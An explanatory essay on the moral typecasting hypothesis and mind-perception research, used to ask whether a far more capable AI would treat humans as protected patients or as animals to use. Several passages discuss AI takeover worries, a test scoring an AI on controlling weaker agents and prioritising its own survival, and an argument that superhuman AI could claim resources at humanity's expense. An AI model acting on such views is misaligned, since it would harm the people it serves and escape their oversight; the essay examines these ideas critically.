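# Moral typecasting and whether weaker minds are seen as patients deserving protection

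## What are moral agents and moral patients, and what is the worry about superior minds?

Moral typecasting is the hypothesis in social psychology that people tend to see others either as moral agents, who do good or evil, or as moral patients, who have good or evil done to them. The more firmly people see someone in one role, the harder they find it to see that person in the other. Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, psychologists at Harvard, proposed the hypothesis in 2009. It came out of research on mind perception, which studies how people judge, correctly or not, what mental capacities another being has.

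Some writers fear that an AI far more capable than us would treat humans roughly as humans treat animals. Typecasting suggests a more hopeful comparison, with how adults treat infants. Adults do not care less about infants for being far less capable; if anything, they care more. Whether humans could count on similar treatment from an AI depends on several steps, which are easy to confuse unless the terms are kept distinct.

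### Agents, patients and two kinds of mental capacity

Gray and Wegner (2009) begin *Moral Typecasting* with theft, the plainest case. An object is stolen, rather than just lost or acquired, only if somebody took it and somebody suffered as a result. The thief is the moral agent and the victim is the moral patient. In charity, the giver is the agent and the person who benefits is the patient. Psychologists call the pair a moral dyad.

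Philosophers have variously defined moral agents as beings that cause things, intend them, know right from wrong, or can earn praise and blame. Psychologists mostly ask people how responsible or blameworthy someone is. Moral agency in this sense is the perceived capacity to do right or wrong and so to earn praise or blame.

A moral patient is a being that can be wronged or benefited. Gray and Wegner illustrate this with a rifle shot, which means something different when aimed at an old tin can than at a duck, a kitten or a schoolyard. The difference is whether anything in the line of fire can be hurt. Researchers therefore usually measure moral patiency, the degree to which people see a being as a moral patient, by asking how sensitive it is to pain or pleasure.

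Moral agency and moral patiency both come in degrees. An adult who breaks a neighbour's window owes the neighbour an apology and a new pane, but an infant who pulls over a lamp owes nobody anything. If each of them burns a hand on a stove, though, most people will feel more sympathy for the infant.

Two more terms, agency and experience, describe minds rather than morals. Agency (as distinct from moral agency) is the perceived capacity to think, plan and control oneself. A surgeon and a bank robber may have equal amounts of it. Experience is the perceived capacity to feel, which includes pain, pleasure, fear and hunger. *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality* (Gray, Young and Waytz, 2012) illustrates the difference with a puppy and a corporation. People try to protect a puppy from harm and do not blame it for injustice, whereas they give a corporation plenty of responsibility and few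 rights.

All of this concerns how people perceive minds, and those perceptions can change to suit the perceiver. Gray, Young and Waytz describe an experiment in which people who had just eaten beef jerky attributed less mind to cows than people who had eaten cashews did. Dehumanization, which means denying a person or group the mental qualities that seem to make someone fully human, can likewise come from a wish to feel better about harm already done.

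The last term, moral standing, is how far people think a being's interests deserve protection. It differs from patiency because a being can be an obvious moral patient and still have rather modest standing. *Artificial Persons* (2026), a philosophical paper on what would make an AI system a person, illustrates the difference with voting rights. People don't justify denying chimpanzees the vote by claiming that they feel less than humans do. Arguments from sentience (the ability to feel) usually conclude that people should weigh an animal's interests alongside their own, which falls well short of treating it as an equal.

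### The 2007 mind survey

The evidence that people judge minds on two scales comes mainly from an online survey reported in *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), a one-page paper in *Science*. The analysis covered 2,399 completed questionnaires from 2,040 people. Each questionnaire covered one mental capacity, such as the ability to feel pain, and the respondent compared thirteen characters on it in all 78 possible pairs. For each pair, they answered on a five-point scale, from much more of the capacity in one character to much more in the other.

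Seven of the characters were living humans: a seven-week-old fetus, a five-month-old infant, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent. Three were animals: a frog, a family dog and a wild chimpanzee. The other three were a dead woman, God, and Kismet, a robot that responds to social signals with its gaze, its face and a kind of babble. *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) reproduces the photograph and the one- or two-line description of each character. Some descriptions were less neutral than others. The man was described as an accountant in New York, while the dog was a spaniel called Charlie and "a beloved member of the Graham family".

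There were eighteen capacities. For each one the researchers averaged the scores of every character, then looked at which capacities rose and fell together from character to character. Factor analysis, the technique they used, searches for a small number of underlying dimensions that would account for such a pattern. It produced two:

- Experience covered eleven capacities: hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy.
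- Agency covered seven: self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought.

Some capacities belong clearly to either experience or agency, while others belong almost equally to both. A loading measures how closely a capacity follows a dimension, with 1 as the maximum. Hunger loads 0.97 on experience and 0.15 on agency, while self-control loads 0.18 and 0.97. Consciousness loads 0.71 and 0.69, and thought 0.68 and 0.73, so either could almost as well have gone on the other list. "Morality", explained in the questionnaire as telling right from wrong and trying to do right, loads 0.93 on agency, so the agency scale already includes some moral agency.

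Gray and Wegner's later paper describes how respondents rated the characters on agency and experience. They rated normal adults, including themselves, high on both. They saw the infant and the animals as having experience without agency, the fetus and the man in a vegetative state as having some experience and little agency, and the dead woman as having neither. They saw God and the robot as agents with little capacity to feel. People seem to see newer machines in much the same way. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports that people tend to credit systems such as ChatGPT with more moral agency than patiency.

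Six further questionnaires asked for personal judgments in place of mental capacities, and two of these matter most for typecasting. In one, respondents imagined that both characters had caused a person's death and chose which deserved punishment more. In the other, they imagined being forced to harm one of the two and said which would be more painful for them to harm. The correlations, taken across the thirteen characters, were these:

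| Judgment | Correlation with agency | Correlation with experience |
|---|---|---|
| Deserves punishment | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Painful to harm | 0.26 | 0.85 |

People are more willing to punish a being when they see more agency in it, and more reluctant to harm it when they see more experience in it. Gray, Gray and Wegner concluded that agency is linked to moral agency and responsibility, and experience to moral patiency and "hence to rights and privileges".

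The correlation between a character's agency and respondents' reluctance to harm it was 0.26, so respondents were, if anything, slightly more reluctant to harm characters with more agency. With only thirteen characters, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the figure is weak evidence in either direction. But it gives no support to the idea that low agency itself protects a character. How much a character seemed to feel did protect it in this survey, and an infant seems to feel a great deal and also happens to lack agency.

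The other four judgments support the same conclusion more strongly. Both dimensions correlated positively (0.38 to 0.72) with liking a character, wanting to make it happy, believing it had a soul, and choosing to save it from an event that would destroy all trace of it. People therefore tended to favour characters with more agency when choosing which to save.

None of the six questionnaires included a question about rights. Gray, Young and Waytz later wrote that participants had assessed whether the characters deserved moral rights, but the closest question was about how painful participants would find it to harm a character. A person's distress at hurting a spaniel is a reasonable clue to what they think the spaniel is owed, but it may also come partly from concern for the Grahams, the family the dog belongs to.

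Later researchers have also disagreed about the number of dimensions, and Pauketat and colleagues cite work that finds one, two or three. *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?* reports four studies that used a longer list of capacities and found three dimensions: affect, moral and mental regulation, and "reality interaction", roughly the capacities for dealing with the outside world. A single dimension would most weaken any hope drawn from typecasting, because a being that ranks low in thought would then tend to rank low in feeling too. There was some sign of a single dimension in the 2007 data. Before the analysts rotated the axes, the first factor accounted for 88 percent of the variance and the second for 8 percent.

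### From two scales to a trade-off

The typecasting hypothesis requires the two qualities to be opposed, not just distinct. Gray and Wegner base this opposition on the structure of the moral dyad. Some relationships run both ways, since if one glove belongs with another, the second also belongs with the first. Others run only one way, as when one person dominates another. Moral acts are mostly one-way, with one party stealing or rescuing and the other being robbed or rescued. Gray and Wegner propose that observers carry these roles over from the single act to the person, so once we see someone as a villain or a hero, we find it hard to picture that person as hurt or in need. They offer Hitler and Gandhi as people who are hard to imagine as vulnerable, and Tiny Tim, the disabled boy in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, as someone who is hard to imagine as responsible for much.

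Two predictions follow. The first is that someone who occupies one role should seem to lack the capacities of the other, so moral agents should seem less sensitive to pain and moral patients less open to blame. The second, known as dyadic completion, is that whoever is paired with an agent should start to look like a patient, and vice versa.

There is an apparent conflict with the survey, which had placed agency and experience at right angles, as two independent scales. Gray and Wegner's answer is to turn the axes by 45 degrees. If E is a character's score for experience and A its score for agency, the new axes are

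(E + A)/√2 and (E − A)/√2.

The sum measures how much mind a character seems to have, so an adult and a dead woman are far apart on it. Typecasting is a claim about the difference, which measures the kind of mind a character seems to have. An infant and God are far apart on that measure.

The rotation shows only that the hypothesis is compatible with the survey. The analysis forces the two factors to be uncorrelated, so it could not have revealed a trade-off between them even if people make one. Gray and Wegner had to look for the trade-off in experiments. They varied how much someone seemed like an agent or a patient and measured the other quality.

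The two axes also help frame the question of whether a superior mind would see the gap between itself and a human as one of amount, like the gap between an adult and a frog, or one of kind, like the gap between a parent and a baby.

### The worry

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has given the best-known statement of the pessimistic answer. He wrote that anyone who wants to know how super-intelligent cyborgs might treat ordinary humans should start with how humans treat their less intelligent animal cousins (quoted on Quotewise, a quotation site). He granted that the analogy is imperfect but called it "the best archetype we can actually observe rather than just imagine". He makes the same comparison in his book *Homo Deus*. O'Connell (2016), in *Superhuman after all*, summarised it as saying that ordinary people would fare no better under superior beings, whether artificial intelligences or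 technologically upgraded billionaires, than animals now fare under us.

Spiked's review *Homo Deus* (2016) complained that Harari imagined a transformed mankind without explaining why the transformation would happen, and attributed his certainty to his veganism. The remark about veganism is unfair, but the demand for a mechanism is reasonable, because the precedent Harari offers applies only if whatever produced it is present again.

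Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025) point out in *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* that humans breed animals for their own purposes, treat pets almost as persons and livestock as equipment, and protect laboratory animals with ethical rules while justifying their suffering by the knowledge gained. They see "a value hierarchy grounded in intelligence itself" behind much of this. Their paper proposes a test for whether an AI has begun to relate to weaker agents in the same way. The test scores the AI from 0 to 1 on how far it uses weaker agents for its own ends, how far it controls them, how much it cares for them without direct benefit to itself, and how much priority it gives to its own survival. An AI passes if it scores high on use, control and self-preservation and its score on care lies within set bounds. This seems a fair description of how humans have treated animals,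 since humans do care about them, but that care has not greatly limited how they use them.

Put as an argument, the worry has three premises:

1. A mind far more capable than ours will judge humans to be low in capability.
2. Humans give less concern to beings they judge to be low in capability.
3. A mind with human-like social instincts would do as humans do.

It follows that such a mind would give humans less concern.

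The first premise is hard to reject, at least as a comparison. The third is a conditional, and how much it frightens anyone should depend on how human they expect the mind to be. Harari's cyborgs would start out as people, so they would have human instincts. An artificial mind might lack them, in which case the human record with animals is weak evidence about whether it would treat us well or badly. The analogy may fail in other ways too. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *the animals and humans analogy for ai risk* objects that animals did not create human beings, while humans would have created the AI. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, doubts that this would protect us much. Care for one's parents may be a product of biology and human society, and an artificial mind need not feel bound by it.

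Van Belle's paper lists eight principles that a sentient superintelligence might hold and gives a rough confidence level for each. Van Belle has high confidence in a "gradualist principle", under which beings of lower sentience get fewer rights and resources, and low confidence in a principle that moral qualities such as compassion grow with sentience. But Van Belle also has high confidence in a principle of caution, which would extend protection to beings whose sentience is lower or unknown, so the list does not predict how a superintelligence would treat less sentient beings. Van Belle says that no empirical evidence supports the list.

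Philosophers have a similar-sounding but different worry, that a superior mind might be right to put itself first. On hierarchical theories of moral status, beings with greater cognitive or emotional capacities matter more. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) concludes that, if so, artificial agents with superhuman status could acquire a legitimate claim on scarce resources at humanity's expense. In *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asks whether moral status might instead have a maximum that humans have already reached, so that other beings could be at most our equals. His essay *Superhuman Moral Standing* gives some support for this view by noting that we do not normally say people deserve more consideration because they feel more joy and suffering than others or are more rational. Experiments on how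 people judge one another cannot settle which theory is correct, but they bear on what a mind with our habits of judgment would be likely to do.

### The typecasting reply and what it needs

The reply is that the second premise combines agency and experience under "capability", although people respond to the two quite differently. Humans don't generally care less about beings that think less well than they do, as their concern for infants shows. People tend to see beings that seem unable to plan or answer for themselves as patients, and to feel protective of them. So a superior mind with human instincts might see clumsy, short-sighted and easily hurt creatures more as children to protect than as livestock to use.

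This is a decent reply, and it has some evidence behind it. It also needs four separate things to be true.

**Low agency must not lower perceived patiency.** The hypothesis links patiency to *moral* agency, but the worry is about agency in general, the capacity to think and plan, so the reply has to connect the two. It also has to explain why few people would save a frog before an accountant, even though the frog has less agency. People may protect infants because they are human, small, or ours, and not because they are incompetent. Defenders of the reply also tend to overlook that a superior mind might not see humans as helpless. It might blame us for building it, confining it, or doing terrible things to other animals. Typecasting would then work against us because, according to the hypothesis, people have trouble seeing the pain of those they hold responsible.

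**Patiency must bring protection of the right kind.** Reluctance to hurt a being, keeping it alive and letting it run its own life are different kinds of protection. The 2007 respondents treated the first two differently. A character's agency made little difference to their answers about harming it, but counted in its favour when they chose whom to save. Even a much-loved dog does not run its own life, since people decide where it lives and whether it has puppies. Humans given excellent care on the same terms would avoid the treatment farm animals get, but many of them would still call the outcome a disaster.

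**Protection must hold even when it requires sacrifice.** In the harm questionnaire, respondents imagined having to harm one of two characters and stood to gain nothing from either choice. In farming, people do gain from the harm. Most people who eat pigs don't believe that pigs feel nothing, but their concern for pigs gives way to price and habit. A superior mind might have to give up land, energy or freedom of action to leave room for humans, and we can predict little about what it would do then from sympathy that requires no sacrifice.

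**The pattern must carry over to an artificial mind.** Everyone who answered the mind survey was human, so typecasting, if it is real, is a fact about human observers. They grew up in families, were once infants, and may well have evolved to respond to the young. An AI could learn the pattern from human writing, or developers could build it in. Geoffrey Hinton hopes to build in something like maternal instincts, according to Zhao in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. An AI could also lack the pattern, or express it in words without acting on it.

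## What did the first experiments on moral typecasting find?

Gray and Wegner used short questionnaires to look for the trade-off between moral agency and moral patiency. They surveyed people in dining halls, shopping centres and train stations on and near an urban university campus. The questionnaires described accidents, crimes and good deeds, and asked who was responsible or who felt more pain.

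Most of the answers fitted the hypothesis. But only some of the studies involve anyone less capable than an ordinary adult, and those bear most directly on how a superior mind might see humans. Most of the others show that people see heroes and villains as feeling less than others do. That could be true even if weakness didn't make anyone seem more sensitive.

### From a single act to a lasting role

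Gray and colleagues argue that people recognise wrongdoing using a mental template, much as they recognise dogs. Some dogs lack fur, a tail or a bark, but the word "dog" still brings to mind an animal with all three. The template for wrongdoing contains one mind that intends harm and another that suffers it. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, Schein and Gray (2018) use an invented verb to show how little else people need: "The man intentionally gished the little girl, who cried." Readers don't know what gishing is, but they conclude that the man did something immoral.

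One person cannot easily fill both roles in the template. Taking money out of your own wallet, for example, is not theft, because the thief and the victim would be the same person. Gray and colleagues argue that this holds even for suicide, which looks like a counterexample, because people still find a second party, either the family left behind as victims or whoever drove the person to it as the culprit.

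The moral role a person plays in one event then sticks to them, which Gray and colleagues compare to the typecasting of actors. Leonard Nimoy played the coldly rational Spock in *Star Trek*, and audiences assumed that he was rational too and had trouble accepting him in other roles. He called his first autobiography *I Am Not Spock* and his second *I Am Spock*. Gray and colleagues also compare people to Necker cubes, line drawings that seem to flip between two orientations without showing both at once.

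The *Moral Identity Picture Scale* (2021) describes four moral roles. Heroes and villains are agents, while beneficiaries and victims are patients. Typecasting groups heroes with villains because both do things to others, even though people feel very differently about them. In *The Psychology of Victimhood in the Law*, Gray, Devine and Kubin call victimhood "sticky" because people rarely change their minds once they have decided who the victim or the culprit is. One result, they write, is that people continue to condemn those who have been exonerated.

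Dyadic completion, the last part of the mechanism, is the tendency to infer a missing culprit or victim. Gray and colleagues illustrate it with the Kanizsa triangle, in which three discs with wedges cut out of them make viewers see a triangle that nobody drew. Similarly, people who see a culprit should tend to see a victim. In one experiment they describe, participants felt more pain from electric shocks that someone gave on purpose than from shocks of the same voltage given by accident. In another, the more immoral people thought flag burning was, the more painful they rated unrelated injuries such as a stubbed toe. Their opinion of flag burning was not linked to how disgusting they found a glass of vinegar, so a generally bad mood does not explain the result. People can also infer a culprit when they see suffering. In medieval France, people who found a pig beside a dead child put the pig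 on trial, convicted it and hanged it.

Other researchers dispute the template. Arico (2012), in *Breaking Out of Moral Typecasting*, argues that the agent-patient dyad is far too narrow to capture all of morality, or even moral psychology. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* objects that, under the theory, a situation is moral if and only if it has an intending agent and a suffering patient, whereas decades of research have found that people's categories shift with context. Schein and Gray call the template "fuzzy" and treat harm as a matter of degree. They also concede that the theory's early claims, including those in Gray and colleagues' 2012 paper, "outpaced the evidence".

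Typecasting could withstand most of this criticism, since it might describe cases with an obvious culprit and an obvious victim even if other wrongs have neither. A bigger problem for anyone who hopes typecasting will protect weaker minds is that it starts with a moral act. A being that merely thinks slowly has not done or suffered anything, so it is unclear why people would cast it as a patient. Gray and Wegner could answer that a being too limited to be responsible cannot be the agent, which leaves only the patient's role. But the same reasoning would make a stone a patient, and nobody sees a stone as one.

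Stereotypes may partly determine whom people cast as patients. Gray, Devine and Kubin think that people have a stereotype of what a victim looks like, and that it doesn't fit powerful people such as strong men. *A feminine advantage in the domain of harm* similarly suggests that people more easily imagine men as perpetrators and women as victims. If so, looking weak could be enough to get someone cast as a patient before anything has happened. It would take experiments to show whether being less intelligent has the same effect.

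### Children and a man with a severe mental disability

In Study 1a, 69 participants saw pictures of Sam and Roger, each of whom was either 5 or 25 years old. Sam pushes a tray of glasses off a table, and a shard cuts Roger's leg. Participants rated, on seven-point scales, how responsible Sam was, how intentional his behaviour was, and how much pain Roger felt.

Participants held Sam less responsible when he was five and thought he had acted less intentionally. They also thought Roger felt more pain when he was five. Klein and colleagues (2018) later reproduced the difference in responsibility in *Many Labs 2*, with a slightly larger effect.

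The result fits typecasting, but it can also be explained without it. Adults have different reasons for thinking that small children don't foresee consequences and that a cut hurts them more. A person's young age could therefore lower ratings of responsibility and raise ratings of pain without either judgment affecting the other. Respondents also never rated both qualities in the same person, since they judged Sam's responsibility and Roger's pain.

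Study 1b is closer to the worry about superior minds, because the less capable person is an adult. Sixty people each read about one of two men. Matthew has a severe mental disability and the mental functioning of an eight-year-old, though he can learn even complex tasks with enough training. Chris is in his twenties, has many memories, "some happy and some sad", and feels that he is a decent guy.

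Respondents then imagined their man killing someone and stealing a painting for a mafia boss, and defusing a bomb and rescuing hostages for a police sergeant. Gray and Wegner had somebody else order each act because otherwise the ratings of responsibility might all have bunched at the top of the scale. Respondents rated how responsible the man was for each act and how intentional it was. They also rated how far they agreed that he "can experience pain" and "can experience pleasure". The averages, out of seven, were these:

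| | Matthew | Chris |
|---|---|---|
| Moral agency (responsibility and intention) | 4.25 | 5.54 |
| Moral patiency (pain and pleasure) | 5.83 | 4.28 |

Both gaps were large, at roughly one standard deviation. Respondents gave Matthew less credit for rescuing the hostages and less blame for the killing, and they thought him more capable of both pleasure and pain. Reluctance to blame disabled people would not alone explain all of these differences.

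Chris's rating of 4.28 is oddly low, though. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so if the rating is taken literally, people were almost undecided about whether an ordinary young man can feel pain and pleasure, just after reading about his happy and sad memories. Hardly anyone doubts that he can, so respondents may instead have rated how sensitive he was compared with other people. The figures are therefore better evidence of a difference between the two men than of how much feeling people attribute to either.

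This is the paper's best evidence for the hopeful view, because people rated a less capable adult as feeling more. But the two descriptions differ in more than ability. Matthew's includes a diagnosis and a comparison to a child, while the other is a sketch of a contented man with a past. Matthew's description may have made people think of childhood or dependence, and either could have raised their ratings of his feelings. Arico argues more generally that the differences in Gray and Wegner's studies may come from confounding features of the characters rather than from typecasting.

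Matthew also has both less agency and less moral agency. Gray and Wegner ran two further studies to separate these, and concluded that moral agency mattered, rather than agency in general. And no one in Study 1b had to decide how to treat either man.

### Heroes and villains

The next question was whether people with unusually high moral agency seem to feel less than ordinary adults. In Study 2, 38 people judged fourteen targets:

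- three good agents: Mother Teresa, the Dalai Lama and Martin Luther King Jr.
- three bad agents: Osama bin Laden, Hitler and the serial killer Ted Bundy
- three patients: an orphan, a victim of date rape and a man with Down's syndrome
- five neutral people, including Britney Spears, Prince Harry and a network administrator

Respondents imagined each of them stepping barefoot on a piece of glass hidden in a carpet, and circled one of a row of cartoon faces to show how much it hurt. They also rated how much blame or praise each person deserved for their actions in life, from 1 for extreme blame to 7 for extreme praise. Gray and Wegner took the distance from the midpoint as the measure of moral agency:

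moral agency = |rating − 4|

Hitler and Mother Teresa could therefore both score 3, while someone who deserved neither blame nor praise would score 0.

Across the fourteen targets, the correlation between this score and pain was −0.67. It was −0.64 without the villains and −0.66 without the heroes, so targets seemed to feel less pain whether respondents admired or loathed them. In a second version, respondents estimated how long each target could keep a hand in ice water. Gray and Wegner treated shorter times as greater sensitivity, and the correlation between sensitivity and moral agency was −0.78.

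However, this score measures a person's record more than their capacity to do right or wrong. A network administrator has as much of that capacity as anyone, but respondents had no reason to think he deserved much praise or blame. People might well also think of the famous agents as used to hardship, since King went to jail for his cause and the Dalai Lama went into exile.

The correlation is even less informative about weak minds. Only the man with Down's syndrome is on the list because of a mental disability. The orphan and the rape victim are patients because of what happened to them, and a rape victim need not have a weak mind.

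After earlier correlational work, Study 3 tested for a causal effect. Gray and Wegner invented two men, Michael and Jeffrey, and told respondents that the two were alike in every respect except one. Respondents compared them on a scale from 1 ("Definitely Michael") to 7 ("Definitely Jeffrey"), where 4 meant they couldn't decide.

Study 3a varied patiency. Michael was genetically sensitive to pain, Jeffrey was genetically less sensitive, and they stole a car together. Studies 3b and 3c varied moral agency. In 3b, both men worked for an environmentally friendly company whose new chief executive planned to scrap its green policies for profit. Both walked out of a meeting in protest, Jeffrey first. In 3c, they instead tried to introduce polluting policies, and Jeffrey took the lead and fired an employee who disagreed. Scalding coffee then spilled on both men.

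| Study | Respondents | Question | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3a: Michael is more sensitive to pain | 78 | Who is more responsible for the theft? | 4.41, towards Jeffrey |
| 3b: Jeffrey leads a protest | 50 | Who feels more pain from the coffee? | 3.16, towards Michael |
| 3c: Jeffrey leads the polluting policies | 42 | Who feels more pain from the coffee? | 3.64, towards Michael |

All three averages differ from 4 by more than chance would easily explain, but by less than one point. Gray and Wegner take them as evidence that patiency and agency affect each other. They add that 3c goes against the just-world hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, people see others as getting what they deserve, so the worse man should have felt more pain.

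The hopeful argument depends on low agency making someone seem more sensitive, and Study 3 only partly tests that. Study 3a tests the reverse, the effect of sensitivity on blame, and finds that a sensitive man gets slightly less of the blame. Studies 3b and 3c do vary agency, but by making one of two competent adults a leader. Since respondents only compared the men, their answers cannot show whether Michael seemed more sensitive because he followed or Jeffrey seemed less sensitive because he led. The coffee results also have a simpler explanation. Defying a chief executive and firing a dissenter both take toughness, and people may expect tough men to mind pain less.

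### Roles that last and roles that depend on company

Study 5 tested whether a role carries over to unrelated events. The 101 respondents read about Jeffrey and Michael, who were competing for a promotion when Jeffrey hid a vial of cocaine in Michael's desk and got him fired. They then read that each man had short-changed a waitress, and that each had tripped and scraped his hands. Gray and Wegner report that people blamed Michael less than Jeffrey for cheating the waitress and thought he felt more pain from the fall.

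The printed averages, 3.76 for blame and 4.27 for pain, don't match that description. On the scale from Study 3, which Gray and Wegner say they used again, those numbers would mean that Michael deserved more blame and Jeffrey felt more pain. Perhaps the names were swapped on the scale this time and the description left that out. Either way, the averages are only about a quarter of a point from "can't decide", so the effect was small even though respondents had just rated Jeffrey's blame for the cocaine at 4.88 out of 5.

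The pain result is more interesting than the blame result. Observers might reasonably give someone who has just framed a colleague by planting cocaine less benefit of the doubt over a waitress's change, but framing a colleague doesn't make hitting the pavement hurt less. If roles do last, it is better to be seen first as a victim than as a culprit. A mind forming its first opinion of humans could see them as either.

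Study 6 kept one person the same and changed the company. David, a high school science teacher, shares a train cabin with Alex. For some of the 76 respondents, Alex was a decorated Red Cross pilot who had braved most of the world's recent conflicts. For the others he was an eleven-year-old whose parents had died in a car crash and who was on his way to an orphanage, "scared and alone". Terrorists board the train and decide to torture everyone, and later the passengers overthrow them. Respondents rated, on four-point scales, how much torture each of the two could withstand and how responsible each was for the revolt. Gray and Wegner reversed the torture scale to get a measure of sensitivity. The teacher's averages were these:

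| | Beside the orphan | Beside the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for the revolt | 2.46 | 2.07 |
| Sensitivity to pain | 1.54 | 2.07 |

So the same teacher seemed more of an agent when seated next to a patient, and more of a patient when seated next to an agent. Gray and Wegner call this a "phantom dyad" because respondents seemed to give the two passengers complementary roles, although neither had done anything to the other.

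They also call it a contrast effect and compare it to other kinds of perception, and ordinary contrast might be enough to explain it. A science teacher may look tough next to a frightened boy, just as lukewarm water feels hot to a cold hand. The measure of responsibility has another problem. Somebody must have led the revolt, and if the only other named passenger is eleven, the teacher gets more of the credit by elimination.

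Study 6 is still more relevant here than the studies of famous heroes, because the teacher is an ordinary, competent adult who seemed more sensitive to pain when someone more impressive was beside him. Humans next to a far more capable AI would be in a similar position. But an AI deciding how to treat humans would be in the pilot's position, and nobody asked what the pilot would think of the teacher. The respondents were onlookers who compared both passengers.

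### Who gets the pain

In Study 7, participants imagined acting on their perceptions. Gray and Wegner introduce it with the example of an ice cream parlour that has only enough left for one cone when a man and a child walk in. Most people would give the cone to the child, who seems likely to enjoy it more, but would give it to the man if the ice cream tasted awful.

In the study itself, 82 people imagined a drug called Salinex. About half imagined that it caused pain, and the rest that it caused pleasure. One tablet had a slight effect and four had an intense one, but the effects wore off within minutes and did no lasting harm. Respondents divided three tablets between the two people in each of the 21 possible pairs of seven targets: the Dalai Lama, Mother Teresa, a teacher, a radiology technician, an orphan, a victim of date rape, and Ted Bundy.

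Respondents gave Bundy the most pain, followed by the two saintly figures, the ordinary people and then the two victims. They gave out pleasure in the reverse order. One respondent reasoned that the Dalai Lama could "take the pain" after everything he had achieved. Gray and Wegner sometimes heard nervous laughter as people handed out the imaginary pills.

The researchers stress the surprising result that people gave more pain to the saints than to a radiology technician. But the stronger effect was that people gave the saints less pleasure. Whether someone was in the good or the neutral group accounted for 57 percent of the relevant variation in pleasure tablets, compared with 15 percent for pain. The pleasure result could have a more ordinary explanation, since people may have thought a monk and a nun wouldn't want a pleasure drug.

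The treatment of the orphan and the rape victim matters more here because it is the only result in the set where seeming to be a patient brought someone better treatment. Respondents may have been sparing the people they thought most sensitive, as typecasting predicts. They may also have wanted to make up for what the victims had already been through. The instructions also asked respondents to keep in mind that some people might be more sensitive than others, which more or less suggested the reasoning the study was meant to detect.

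Sparing the orphan was also easy, because somebody had to take the tablets and it was never going to be the respondent. The seven targets did not include the man with Down's syndrome from Study 2, so nobody had to choose between an adult of low ability and an adult of ordinary ability, which would be the most informative comparison for the question of weaker minds.

### How much weight the studies can bear

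Gray and Wegner acknowledged that their respondents judged imaginary cases and that almost all the measures were of moral judgment. The results therefore don't show what people would do or feel in front of a real person in pain.

They also worried about experimental demand, the risk that participants guess what a researcher hopes to find and respond accordingly. They argue that some of the results are hard to explain this way, since participants would have no obvious reason to feel pressure to hurt Mother Teresa. But they grant that other judgments do match demand because they are common sense, such as the judgment that children are more vulnerable to pain than adults. Their defence is therefore stronger for the findings about saints than for the finding about children, which matters more to the question of weaker minds.

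The side-by-side comparisons in Studies 3, 5 and 7 may also make the effects look stronger than they are in ordinary life. Gray and Wegner used them because they pick up small effects, and pretesting had shown that some of the effects were harder to see without them. But asking which of two men feels more pain invites people to look for a difference they might never have thought of otherwise, and people seldom get such a prompt outside a study. Study 1b doesn't have this problem, because each respondent read about either Matthew or Chris, not both.

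The studies described here used small convenience samples of 38 to 101 people, with average ages between 22 and 31, all recruited around one university. Xiao, in *A Registered Replication Report of Moral Typecasting Effect*, calls the studies underpowered, meaning they had too few participants to measure the effects reliably. Xiao also objects to the use of single rating items, and to the claim that typecasting works equally for good and evil, which the studies did not test comprehensively. Gray and Wegner had themselves said that the comparison of good and evil deserved a more complete test.

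Several results only just pass the usual test of statistical significance, which requires that chance alone would produce such a result less than 5 percent of the time. They include the coffee result in Study 3c, the scraped hands in Study 5 and the teacher's responsibility for the revolt in Study 6. The evidence for the differences between Matthew and Chris is much stronger. If people saw the two men the same way, differences that large would occur less than once in a thousand experiments.

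## Have the findings held up since 2009?

One of Gray and Wegner's studies has held up very well. Researchers around the world repeated the study about the accident with the tray of glasses, and thousands of new participants judged the accident much as the first 69 had. The other studies seem to have no published replications, including the comparison of Matthew and Chris, which comes closest to the question about weaker minds. Later researchers have mostly applied typecasting to new groups, such as doctors, or moved on to the related idea of vulnerability.

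### The tray of glasses again

*Many Labs 2* tried to replicate 28 published findings, using plans that reviewers had approved in advance. The project had 15,305 participants in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories, and about half of the samples took part in each study. Only 15 of the 28 findings showed a statistically significant effect in the original direction.

For the typecasting study, Klein and colleagues analysed answers from 8,002 people. Some read that a man knocked over the glasses and hurt a small child, while others read that the child knocked them over and hurt the man. Klein and colleagues call the child a baby, although Sam and Roger were five in the original. Participants gave the same three ratings as in 2009, each out of seven. In the table, d is the gap between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations.

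| Rating | Man | Child | d in 2018 | d in 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility, as culprit | 5.41 | 3.77 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Intention, as culprit | 3.62 | 2.73 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Pain, as victim | 4.66 | 5.44 | 0.62 | 0.85 |

If we picked at random one participant who judged the man and one who judged the child, the first would hold the culprit more responsible about three times in four (d = 0.95), and the second would see more pain about two times in three (d = 0.62).

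Klein and colleagues chose in advance to judge whether the finding replicated by ratings of responsibility. Those ratings show that people blame a small child less than a man, as most would expect, but they cannot show that low agency makes anyone seem to suffer more. The pain ratings, a secondary measure, test that more directly. Their effect shrank by about a quarter, which is normal. Klein and colleagues mention earlier replications in which even the successes averaged about 75 percent of the original effect. People seem to think that the child feels more pain, by a fair margin.

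A large sample reduces chance error but doesn't correct flaws in the design. Participants who rated the child's pain had read about a man hurting a child, while those who rated the man's pain had read about a child hurting a man, so the stories differed in both the victim and the person causing the harm. Participants also saw the man's act as more intentional, and Gray and colleagues had described an experiment in which shocks hurt more when someone gave them on purpose. Some of the difference in pain ratings may therefore come from who did the hurting. Similarly, the man may have seemed more responsible partly because his victim was a child. A third story, in which one man hurts another, would have helped to separate these explanations.

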